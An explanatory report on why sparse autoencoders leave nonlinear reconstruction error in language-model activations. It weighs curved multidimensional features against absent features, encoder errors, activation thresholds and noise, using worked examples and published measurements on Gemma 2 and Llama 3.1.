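# Nonlinear error in sparse autoencoders as evidence of curved features in language models

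## Sparse autoencoders, their error, and the explanations on offer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large dictionary learned from data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use SAEs to break a language model's state into parts that a person can name, such as a direction for profanity or one for a neighbourhood of San Francisco. The sum never matches the original state exactly, and the difference is called the SAE error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map from the original state predicts about half of the error vector. The rest, called the nonlinear error, hardly shrinks in some middle layers as the SAE grows.

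One possible reason for the error is that language models store some concepts along curves, which a dictionary of straight directions fits badly. Another is that the error comes from the SAE itself, because of how it selects directions, the limit on how many it can use at once, or the size of its dictionary. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who hopes to explain a whole model with SAEs, because a bigger dictionary fixes some of these problems but not others.

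### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and a few thousand in the smaller Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from Google and Meta, which much of the evidence comes from. Most sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds to.

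SAEs rest on an assumption about how these vectors carry information. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set it out as the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the model represents (they tried several definitions and committed themselves to none). Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ in activation space and a strength $f_i$ that varies with the text, and the activation is the weighted sum

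$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i .$$

The activation has to be a linear function of the feature strengths, but those strengths may depend on the text in a complicated way.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents features in directions that are almost perpendicular, because many more of those fit. The features then interfere with one another, so that one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, because few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always active,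 the network represented only the two most important. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular. The researchers noted that it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of this kind, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does so in two steps:

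$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{h}$, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The number of latents $n$ is the width of the SAE, or its dictionary size. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

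$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + S(\mathbf{h}),$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and $S$ penalises the use of many latents.

The encoder approximates the best combination of latents for each activation with a single matrix multiplication followed by the function $\sigma$. This takes less compute than searching for that combination.

SAE designs differ mostly in $\sigma$ and $S$. Early ones used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, with a penalty on the summed strengths of the latents (the $L_1$ penalty). Because weakening the active latents lowers this penalty, training makes them all a little too weak, an effect called shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided it with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan,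 Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Its penalty counts active latents directly. JumpReLU can use more latents on some tokens than on others, while TopK uses the same number on every token. Much of the later work uses the JumpReLU SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released in *Gemma Scope* for all layers of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found some shrinkage even in these, measuring reconstructions about 10% shorter than the activations.

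A few quantities recur from here on. $L_0$ is the average number of latents active on one input, and for a TopK SAE it simply equals $k$. The SAE error is the vector $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) puts the size of that error on a common scale:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2},$$

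with $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than answering with the mean every time. $R^2$ is one minus this fraction. It applies to any prediction of any target, and the target may be the error vector itself.

A low FVU alone is weak evidence that an SAE is good. Reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ is close to the dimension of the activation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it could have a direction for each one, but it would explain nothing. Comparisons between SAEs of different widths therefore need a fixed $L_0$.

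### The constant term and the "dark matter"

The puzzle about the remaining error began with a curve fit. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained TopK SAEs of many widths, the largest with 16 million latents, on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted to know how the loss, in effect the FVU, falls as the dictionary grows. A power law described the data fairly well, and a power law plus a constant described them substantially better. In the notation of *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a later paper on the same law, the fit reads

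$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

The first term shrinks as width $n$ grows. The second depends on the number of active latents $k$ but not on width.

At $k=32$, the fitted exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.16 and the constant $B$ is about 0.20. Going from 131,000 latents to 16 million lowers the first term from about 0.22 to 0.10, but $B$ stays at 0.20 and makes up two-thirds of the loss at the largest width. Allowing more active latents barely lowers the constant, which is still about 0.18 at $k=128$. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

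They had not expected a constant, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reproduce its input exactly. They said they did not fully understand it, but guessed that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, that the loss on less structured components falls more slowly as width increases, and that at the extreme some part may be Gaussian noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 small. At those rates, making the dictionary a thousand times wider reduces the loss to 76% of its original value on noise and to 17% on real activations. A component whose loss falls that slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant over any range of widths that is practical to train.

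The constant $B(k)$ is weaker evidence than its usual name, "irreducible loss", suggests. *The Geometric Wall* describes it as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given $L_0$, which is too strong if an infinitely wide SAE can capture everything. The fit also comes from only one layer. It supports only the claim that, at this layer, SAEs of every width anyone had tried failed to capture part of the activations.

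The phrase "dark matter" entered the discussion in July 2024, when Chris Olah used it for a different problem, the rare features that an SAE fails to find. His note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, edited by Adam Jermyn, described an SAE that had found 13 million features in Anthropic's model Claude. The SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and had information about small coffee shops. Assuming a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features were still missing, each of them very rare. These features are ordinary directions that a dictionary could include, but they appear too seldom in the data for the SAE to learn them.

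Engels, Smith and Tegmark adopted the phrase a few months later and widened it to cover all the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, whatever its cause. This report uses the phrase in that wider sense. They started from the constant term, and fairly paraphrased the OpenAI team's guess as being about activations with "denser structure" than simple SAE features. There is no mention of curves in the original guess or the paraphrase.

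### Features with more than one dimension

The idea of curved features came from a separate line of work. Modeling an activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength, makes every feature one-dimensional, so a feature can vary only in strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some features need more dimensions. They defined a $d_f$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to each input in the subset where the feature is active.

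That alone would let any two features count as one two-dimensional feature, so the definition must also exclude features that can be split into simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its values splits them into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, that meet either of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, as latitude and longitude might be. The second is that the values are a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of them lower-dimensional, as when each breed of dog has its own direction and only one breed is present at a time. A feature counts as multidimensional if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Real data seldom satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility, for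 instance the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations.

A circle passes the test. However it is rotated, the horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one up to its sign, so the two are never independent, and for most points neither is zero. Features like this, whose values lie on a curved line or surface, are called curved features, or feature manifolds. The best-known example is a circle for the days of the week. A multidimensional feature can also be flat, such as one whose values are spread evenly over a triangle, which could not be split either.

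Whether a curved feature breaks the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Olah argued in the same *Circuits Updates* that the original wording combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought the second claim was much deeper, and a circle can satisfy it. Each point on the circle marks a direction. Moving along that direction changes the feature's intensity, and moving around the circle changes its meaning. He also noted that one could describe the same circle as a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. In his view, continuity would favour the circle, for example if the model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

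An SAE could in principle reconstruct a curved feature of this kind exactly, because the feature lies in a small flat subspace. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so an SAE with latents spanning that plane could reconstruct every point on it. The sparsity penalty makes this difficult. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue that it discourages the SAE from switching on two latents for every point and pushes it to learn many latents around the circle instead.

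Some representations do not fit in a small subspace. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes one in gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time into a single state vector. The researchers trained these networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 entries in the state, stored every symbol along the same directions and marked its position by its scale, with each later symbol smaller than the one before. Decimal digits work in much the same way. The number 0.37 encodes both a 3 and a 7 as one point on a number line, and no direction along the line picks out the 7 alone. The researchers called these onion representations because one has to peel off the larger layers to reach the smaller ones.

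They tested the idea by editing the state and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked in the two smallest networks and always worked in the largest, whose state had 1,024 entries. Edits that assumed the onion worked 83% and 87% of the time in the two smallest. The onion may therefore appear only when the state is too small for separate subspaces. These were also tiny networks trained on one synthetic task, not language models. Engels, Smith and Tegmark list onion features and Gaussian noise as possible components of a dense part of the activations that a sparse dictionary cannot capture. A circle in a plane is not a dense component of this kind, so finding such a dense part would not amount to finding curved features.

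### Four candidate explanations

Apart from noise and onion representations, four things could explain the remaining error. The dictionary may lack latents for ordinary one-dimensional features, most of them rare, in which case a wider SAE or more data would recover them. The decoder may have the right directions while the encoder, limited to a single pass with little computation, activates the wrong latents or gives them the wrong strengths. Even a perfect encoder may have to leave features out because they fall below a threshold or because the limit on active latents has been reached. Or the model may use curved features, which the SAE approximates with many straight directions, leaving a small error wherever the curve passes between them.

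## What predicting the error can and cannot show

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking how well the activation predicts the SAE error. Writing $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the error, they looked for the matrix $B$ and the offset $\mathbf{c}$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{e}-(B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c})\|^2 .$$

The prediction $B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$ is the linear error, and the rest of the SAE's error is the nonlinear error. Dividing the mean square of the nonlinear error by the variance of the activations gives the nonlinear FVU, the share of the variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map explains.

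The meaning of a phrase like "half of the error is linear" depends on how one averages. Engels and colleagues computed $R^2$ for each coordinate of the error vector and took the mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that this mean can differ from the share of the total error variance that the map explains. Suppose an error vector has two coordinates, one with variance 9 that the map predicts perfectly and one with variance 1 that it cannot predict at all. The mean $R^2$ is 50%, but the map explains 90% of the variance. The examples below use the share of total variance.

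### The error is a function of the activation

The SAE error $\mathbf{e}$ can be computed exactly from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and the SAE's weights, by running the SAE and subtracting its output from $\mathbf{x}$. A large enough neural network, trained to predict $\mathbf{e}$ from $\mathbf{x}$, could learn to do the same and would reach an $R^2$ of 1 whatever had caused the error. This holds even if part of the activation is random noise, because the noise is part of the predictor's input. The success of an unrestricted nonlinear predictor is therefore no evidence about how the language model represents anything.

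A restricted predictor's success is informative because it could have failed. If a linear map predicts the error well, the SAE is losing the same directions of activation space in the same proportion on most inputs. Poor prediction shows much less, because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear and its errors will usually be nonlinear in $\mathbf{x}$ even when all the model's features are straight lines. The survey also notes that the split between predictable error and the remainder is relative to one kind of predictor, and that the remainder need not consist of nonlinear features.

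The obvious next step is to predict the error with a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network with a few hidden units between input and output. Engels and colleagues fitted only linear maps with an offset, and published tests of SAE error with a small MLP are hard to find. One of their regressions was still nonlinear in $\mathbf{x}$, because its input was the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which is a nonlinear function of $\mathbf{x}$. It predicted 50% of the nonlinear error of a Gemma 2 SAE. They warned that this figure may mislead, since the nonlinear error is itself partly a function of $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

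A little algebra shows how serious the problem is. Call the nonlinear error $\mathbf{r}$. The reconstruction is then

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{x}-(B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c})-\mathbf{r}.$$

Least squares guarantees that the nonlinear error $\mathbf{r}$ is uncorrelated with $\mathbf{x}$, so the covariance of $\mathbf{r}$ with the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is exactly minus the covariance of $\mathbf{r}$ with itself. Any SAE with nonlinear error must therefore show some correlation between $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The strength of this correlation mostly reflects how large the nonlinear error is relative to the reconstruction in the same directions. A regression on both $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ would predict the whole error perfectly, because the error is the difference between them.

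*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses another restricted nonlinear model. The method freezes a trained SAE, trains a second SAE to reproduce the first one's error on texts from a single domain, and adds the two outputs. The second SAE can use only sparse latents, which limits what it can recover. But its purpose is to supply features that the first SAE missed, and an improvement in the combined reconstruction could come from the linear part of the error, the nonlinear part or both.

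### What the linear split assumes

Engels and colleagues had a more specific reason for expecting the split to be informative. They modelled the activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, and supposed that the SAE learns only the $m$ most common features, with somewhat wrong directions $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ and strengths $\hat{f}_i$. The error then has three parts:

$$\mathbf{e}=\underbrace{\sum_{i>m} f_i\mathbf{v}_i}_{\text{absent features}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\big(f_i\mathbf{v}_i-\hat{f}_i\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}+\text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}).$$

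Absent features are features that have no latent in the SAE. Introduced error is error the SAE adds by representing learned features badly. The dense component could be noise or onion representations.

The linear map separates these parts cleanly under two conditions. First, the absent features and the dense component must lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned features, so that a linear map can isolate them. Second, the introduced error must not be linearly predictable at all. The linear error would then be the absent features plus the dense component, and the nonlinear error would be the introduced error. Engels and colleagues noted that if the perpendicular subspace does not exist, the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on the introduced error, and that if some introduced error is linearly predictable, their method will count it as dense.

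This model has no separate term for curved features. Four cases, simple enough to work out by hand, show which of its terms include them and what else those terms include.

### A straight feature below a threshold

Suppose an ordinary feature has a strength $f$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The SAE has learned the feature's exact direction and reproduces its strength exactly, except where $f$ falls below its latent's JumpReLU threshold of 0.3. The error is $f$ below that threshold and zero otherwise, so the mean squared error is 11% of the feature's variance.

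The best straight-line prediction of this error is $0.126-0.162f$. It slopes downwards because the error vanishes for strong activations. The share of the error it explains is

$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e,f)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(e)\operatorname{Var}(f)}=\frac{(-0.0135)^2}{0.00698\times 0.0833}\approx 0.31 .$$

69% of the error is nonlinear, even though the model has a single straight feature and the SAE has found it. A straight line with an offset explains the other 31%, while a line forced through the origin would explain only 3%. The result also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the positive and negative contributions to the covariance cancel, so a straight line explains none of the error.

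This is all introduced error, but a linear split would attribute about a third of it to absent features or a dense component. The rest is nonlinear and could be mistaken for evidence of curved features, but it comes from a threshold and would shrink quickly if the SAE could use a lower one. The mean squared error is $\theta^3/3$ for a threshold $\theta$, so halving the threshold cuts it to an eighth.

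### A missing direction among straight ones

Suppose four features lie in a plane, pointing up, down, left and right. Each input activates exactly one of them, always with strength 1, and all four are active equally often. The SAE represents up, down and left perfectly but has no latent for right. Its error is the vector $(1,0)$ when right is active and zero in the other three cases.

A linear map has to predict that error from the horizontal coordinate $x_1$, which is 1 for right, $-1$ for left and 0 for up and down. The best fit is $0.25+0.5x_1$. It gives 0.75 for right, where the error is 1. The error is 0 for the other three, but the fit gives 0.25 for up and down and $-0.25$ for left. The map explains two-thirds of the variance and leaves a third as nonlinear error.

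Superposition makes the error nonlinear in this example. Left and right share an axis, so a linear map cannot respond to one without responding to the other. If the missing feature had its own axis, the error would be entirely linear. With the shared axis, a single hidden unit that sets negative values of $x_1$ to zero would predict the error perfectly. A small MLP could therefore predict SAE error very well even in a model with no curved features.

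Engels and colleagues found a larger version of this case in a synthetic test. They generated vectors in 4,000 dimensions as sparse sums of 100,000 random directions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by deleting some of the directions from each sum. They added no noise and no errors in the remaining directions, so a linear map should have recovered the deleted part if absent features produced linear error, but it did not. As they deleted more directions, the unexplained variance followed a parabola that peaked in the middle.

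Crowding predicts this parabola. Suppose that the deleted directions carry a share $p$ of the variance, and that both the deleted and the remaining directions are spread evenly through the space. The best linear prediction of the error is then $p\,\mathbf{x}$. It explains a share $p$ of the error and leaves $p(1-p)$ of the activation variance as nonlinear error, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. If an SAE missed 20% of the variance in this way, only 20% of its error would be linear.

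Features in language models are probably less crowded than that. Engels and colleagues were not very surprised by the result, because others had found that random vectors were a poor stand-in for real activations. When they used SAE reconstructions as the test data and masked some of the latents, the linear map recovered the masked part as they had hoped, no matter how many latents they masked. But those latents stand for features that an SAE had already found. The features it missed may be packed more tightly, and nobody has a list of them to check.

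### A circle that the SAE misses

Suppose the model has a curved feature, a circle in a plane perpendicular to everything else, and the SAE has no latents in that plane. The error is then the part of the activation that lies in the plane. Projecting a vector onto a plane is linear, so a linear map predicts the error perfectly and the nonlinear error is zero.

The argument holds for any shape in the plane, for a sphere in its own three-dimensional subspace, and for Gaussian noise in a subspace of any size. An SAE that learned none of a model's curved features could therefore leave them entirely in the linear part of its error, which Engels and colleagues attribute mainly to absent features and the dense component.

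### A circle that the SAE tiles

The case that people have in mind when they connect nonlinear error to curved features is different again. Here the SAE tiles the circle, covering it with many latents that are each active on one stretch. Let $N$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, with only the nearest one active for each point and free to take the best strength. If the point lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the latent's direction, the closest the latent can get leaves an error of length $|\sin\varphi|$. The angle ranges evenly between $-\pi/N$ and $\pi/N$, so the mean squared error is

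$$m=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right).$$

With four latents, $m$ is 0.18, and with eight it is 0.05. The variance of points on the circle is 1, so $m$ is also the FVU.

Rotating the arrangement by one latent leaves it unchanged, so the best linear prediction of the error is a multiple of $\mathbf{x}$, and that multiple is $m$. The prediction has variance $m^2$ and the error has variance $m$, so the linear share of the error's variance is also $m$. The error is 82% nonlinear with four latents and 95% nonlinear with eight. As the tiling gets finer, the error shrinks and a larger share of it is nonlinear. A small MLP would have trouble predicting it, because the error jumps at the border between every pair of neighbouring latents.

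If two latents may be active at once, any point on the circle can be written as a sum of its two neighbouring directions with positive strengths. The nonlinear error is then zero, although the circle is as curved as before.

The error in the tiled case also does not depend on the feature being a circle. Suppose instead that the plane holds two independent one-dimensional features whose strengths follow the same bell curve around zero, so that the points form a round cloud. If the same $N$ latents tile the plane and only one can be active at a time, the FVU and the linear share are both still $m$, because the error at each point is proportional to its distance from the centre and otherwise depends only on its angle. In both cases, the error arises because there are more dimensions to cover than active latents. Measuring the linear and nonlinear error would therefore not distinguish this case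 from the circle.

Curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient for nonlinear error. A threshold or a crowded missing direction produces nonlinear error without any curvature. A curved feature produces no nonlinear error if the SAE misses it entirely or can use enough latents at once to represent it.

### How quickly tiling should work

The tiled circle makes a testable prediction. For large $N$, $m$ is close to $\pi^2/(3N^2)$, so doubling the number of latents on the circle cuts the squared error to about a quarter. A nonlinear error that barely changes with width does not match this prediction.

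Features of higher dimension respond more slowly. Consider a curved feature with $d$ dimensions, counting a circle as one and the surface of a sphere as two. Halving the width of every patch takes $2^d$ times as many patches, so $N$ latents cover patches whose width is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. The distance from a typical point to the nearest latent shrinks at the same rate, and the squared error therefore falls roughly as

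$$N^{-2/d}.$$

Going from 16,000 latents to a million makes a dictionary 64 times wider. If every curved feature gets 64 times as many latents, its squared error falls by a factor of about 4,100 at $d=1$ and 64 at $d=2$. At $d=10$ it falls by 56%, and at $d=50$ by only 15%. The exponent at $d=50$ is 0.04, the same as Gao and colleagues measured for SAEs trained on Gaussian noise, so a sweep over widths could not distinguish a fifty-dimensional curved feature from such noise.

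The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes one active latent per point. If the SAE has enough active latents to span the surface's tangent plane at each patch, the only error left is the surface's departure from that plane. This departure grows as the square of the patch width, so the squared error falls as $N^{-4/d}$, and the predicted reduction at $d=50$ is 28% instead of 15%. Curvature multiplies this error, since a more sharply curved surface leaves its tangent plane sooner. *The Geometric Wall* bases its predictions on the same distinction between dimension, which increases the number of latents needed to span the surface, and curvature, which shrinks the region each latent can serve.

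A bigger caveat is that an SAE made 64 times wider may use its extra latents for rare words and add almost none to its circles. The latents would then still tile the circles coarsely, and the circles' contribution to the error would barely change, whatever the value of $d$.

In either case, curvature makes the error decline slowly, but in the formula it still goes to zero for every finite $d$. The survey also concludes that curvature alone does not establish that any error would remain at infinite width. A circle of weekdays tiled ever more finely cannot explain a nonlinear error that barely changes over a 64-fold increase in width. For curved features to explain it, they must have dozens of dimensions or the SAE must be neglecting them.

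### What would tell the explanations apart

A single $R^2$ cannot decide between the candidate explanations, but they differ in how the nonlinear error should respond when the SAE changes. The relevant measure is the amount of nonlinear error (the nonlinear FVU) rather than its share of the total error, which also depends on the linear error. If the linear error falls from 10% of the variance to 4% while the nonlinear error stays at 10%, the nonlinear share rises from 50% to 71%. This distinction matters most when the training data changes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text leave a smaller error, a larger share of which is nonlinear. Learning more of the straight features in that domain would be enough to produce this result.

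The encoder is the easiest part to test by itself. Researchers can keep the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed, and replace the encoder's single pass with a search for the best combination of latents on each input. The resulting improvement is the amortisation gap. Errors from absent features and coarse tiling should remain almost unchanged, because they are faults of the dictionary.

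Retraining the SAE with a new kind of encoder is a less clean test, because the dictionary changes as well. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. It finds that when a design ignores the fact that some concepts are not linearly separable, or that concepts differ in dimension, the SAE fails on concepts with those properties. A new design may therefore find different concepts, not just activate the old ones more accurately.

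*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) suggests that dark matter may consist of features that no single linear map could read from the activation, a hypothesis that falls between the encoder and dictionary explanations. The paper's encoder, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit, picks one latent, subtracts its contribution, and uses the remainder to pick the next. After a few steps, the remainder is a nonlinear function of the activation, so later latents can respond to such features. The activation would still be a sum of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis says, but reading the features out would be nonlinear. The missing direction in the plane above is a very simple example.

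More active latents should reduce the error from both thresholds and curves, so a fall in the nonlinear error at higher $L_0$ does little to show which is the cause. Two latents are enough for a circle, but a fifty-dimensional feature would need at least fifty, which is most of the active latents in an SAE with an $L_0$ of 60. If the curves have that many dimensions, the curvature and sparsity-limit explanations predict nearly the same effects of changing the width, $L_0$ or encoder. Comparing layers is then the main remaining way to distinguish them, provided that one can measure curvature and dimension in each layer independently of the SAE.

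The table shows how the nonlinear FVU should change under each explanation. The entries are based on the examples and estimates above. They are only tendencies, because a real SAE probably has several of these problems at once.

| Explanation | Wider SAE, same $L_0$ | Higher $L_0$, same width | Better encoder, same dictionary and $L_0$ | Narrower training data | Differences between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
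| Absent one-dimensional features | Falls as the SAE learns them, along with the linear error | Little change | Little change | Falls, because latents go to the domain's rarer features | Larger where the model has more rare features in crowded directions |
| Encoder errors (amortisation gap) | No fall, and perhaps a rise as similar latents multiply | Either direction | Falls clearly | Falls if fewer similar latents compete | Larger where the active latents overlap more |
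| Threshold or limit on active latents | Roughly constant | Falls | Little change | Falls only if the texts use fewer features per token | Larger where more features are active at once |
| Curved features, few dimensions | Falls steeply if the new latents go to the curves | Falls to near zero after a few extra latents per curve | Little change | Falls if the texts cover only part of each curve, or if more latents go to it | Larger where curvature is higher |
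| Curved features, dozens of dimensions | Barely falls | Falls slowly | Little change | Falls if the texts cover fewer of the dimensions | Larger where dimension and curvature are higher |
| Noise or another dense component | Barely falls | Falls slowly | Little change | Little change | Follows the amount of dense material, not curvature |

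## Measuring how much of the error a linear map predicts

Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps to the errors of 329 SAEs that other groups had trained and released. Most come from Gemma Scope and cover the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The rest come from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Scope has only two SAE widths per layer, and all its SAEs have an $L_0$ of 50, so it helped them compare layers but not study width. They studied width using layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one, which are near the middle of their networks and have the most SAEs.

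Engels and colleagues worked almost entirely on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B in the March 2025 revision of their October 2024 paper. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the following month adds the other models and layers, so its ranges are wider.

The text came from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English writing. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each map on a random 150,000 of these and computed $R^2$ on the other 97,000. For Gemma 2 9B, the map has 3,584 weights and an offset for each coordinate of the error. This gave about 42 training activations per parameter, which left little room for ordinary overfitting.

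The random subset seems to consist of single tokens rather than whole passages. If so, the same 300 passages supply both the training and the test data, and a map could learn something specific to a passage, such as its topic, and do better on the test tokens than on new text. This would inflate the $R^2$ values somewhat, but probably by a similar amount at every width.

### Predicting the size of the error

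The simplest regression predicts a single number, the squared length of the error, from the activation:

$$\min_{\mathbf{a},\,c}\ \mathbb{E}\big(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}+c-\|\mathbf{e}\|^2\big)^2 .$$

Engels and colleagues report an $R^2$ between 70% and 95% across all widths, values of $L_0$, layers and models, and between 86% and 95% in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The 70% is probably not a true minimum, because when they compare layers, they describe $R^2$ as low in the first few layers, between 80% and 95% through most of the network, and falling steeply near the end.

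They compared the activation with four simpler predictors on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with 131,000 latents: the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation, and the model's loss on that token. All four did much worse than the activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. So the length of the activation and the model's loss don't fully explain the size of the error.

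It may seem odd that a linear function can predict a squared length at all. Suppose the error is a sum of missing features in perpendicular directions, with strengths $f_i$. Its squared length is $\sum_i f_i^2$, while a linear function can compute any weighted sum $\sum_i s_i f_i$. If every feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, then $f_i^2=s_i f_i$ and the prediction is exact. Varying strengths make it worse, but not by much. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is $3/\sqrt{11}\approx 0.90$. (Engels and colleagues give 0.73 for this case, but the formula they derive yields 0.90.)

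In the March 2025 version, they concluded from the high $R^2$ that the errors consist mostly of sparse, nearly perpendicular features that the SAE has yet to learn. Such features would produce a high $R^2$, but so would many other things, so the result is weak evidence about what the errors contain. For example, an SAE's error might point in an unpredictable direction but always be twice as long on program code as on prose. A linear map could then predict the squared length perfectly from any activation that linearly encodes whether the text is code, but no linear map could predict the error vector.

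The same objection applies to their comparison of SAEs of different widths. For every pair of SAEs in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an $L_0$ near 60, they predicted the larger one's error on each token from the smaller one's:

$$\min_{c,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big(c\,\|\mathbf{e}_{\text{small}}\|^2+b-\|\mathbf{e}_{\text{large}}\|^2\big)^2 .$$

$R^2$ was high overall and fell as the difference between the two widths grew. A small SAE's errors can therefore be used to predict which tokens a larger one will reconstruct badly. But the same tokens would stay hard to reconstruct if they contained very rare features, finely curved ones, or too many features for the available latents. The result is also not very surprising, because total error falls slowly as SAEs get wider. According to the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted, an SAE with a million latents has about 70% of the squared error of one with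 16,000.

### Predicting the error vector

The regression relevant to curved features predicts the whole error vector from the activation, which splits the error into linear and nonlinear parts. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found an $R^2$ between 30% and 72%, depending on the SAE. Across the larger set of layers and models in the published version, the range is 15% to 72%. $R^2$ falls as the SAE gets wider and as $L_0$ rises, whereas the size of the error becomes easier to predict at higher $L_0$ in most of the layers they examined.

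The abstract summarises these results as a linear map predicting "about half" of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Both figures fit layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the range for the error vector is centred on 51% and the range for its norm is 86% to 95%. They stayed in the abstract when the study expanded to more SAEs, though they describe that wider set less well. The predictable share of the error vector depends on the width and $L_0$ of the SAE tested, so "half" is not a general property of language models.

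The map could also succeed just because the SAE's reconstructions are too short. If an SAE recovered the direction of every activation $\mathbf{x}$ but made its output 10% too short, the error would be $0.1\,\mathbf{x}$, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. Gemma Scope reconstructions do shrink by 10%, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the map was merely undoing this shrinkage by measuring the angle between the predicted error and the activation. Pure shrinkage would give a cosine similarity close to 1, but they found about 0.5.

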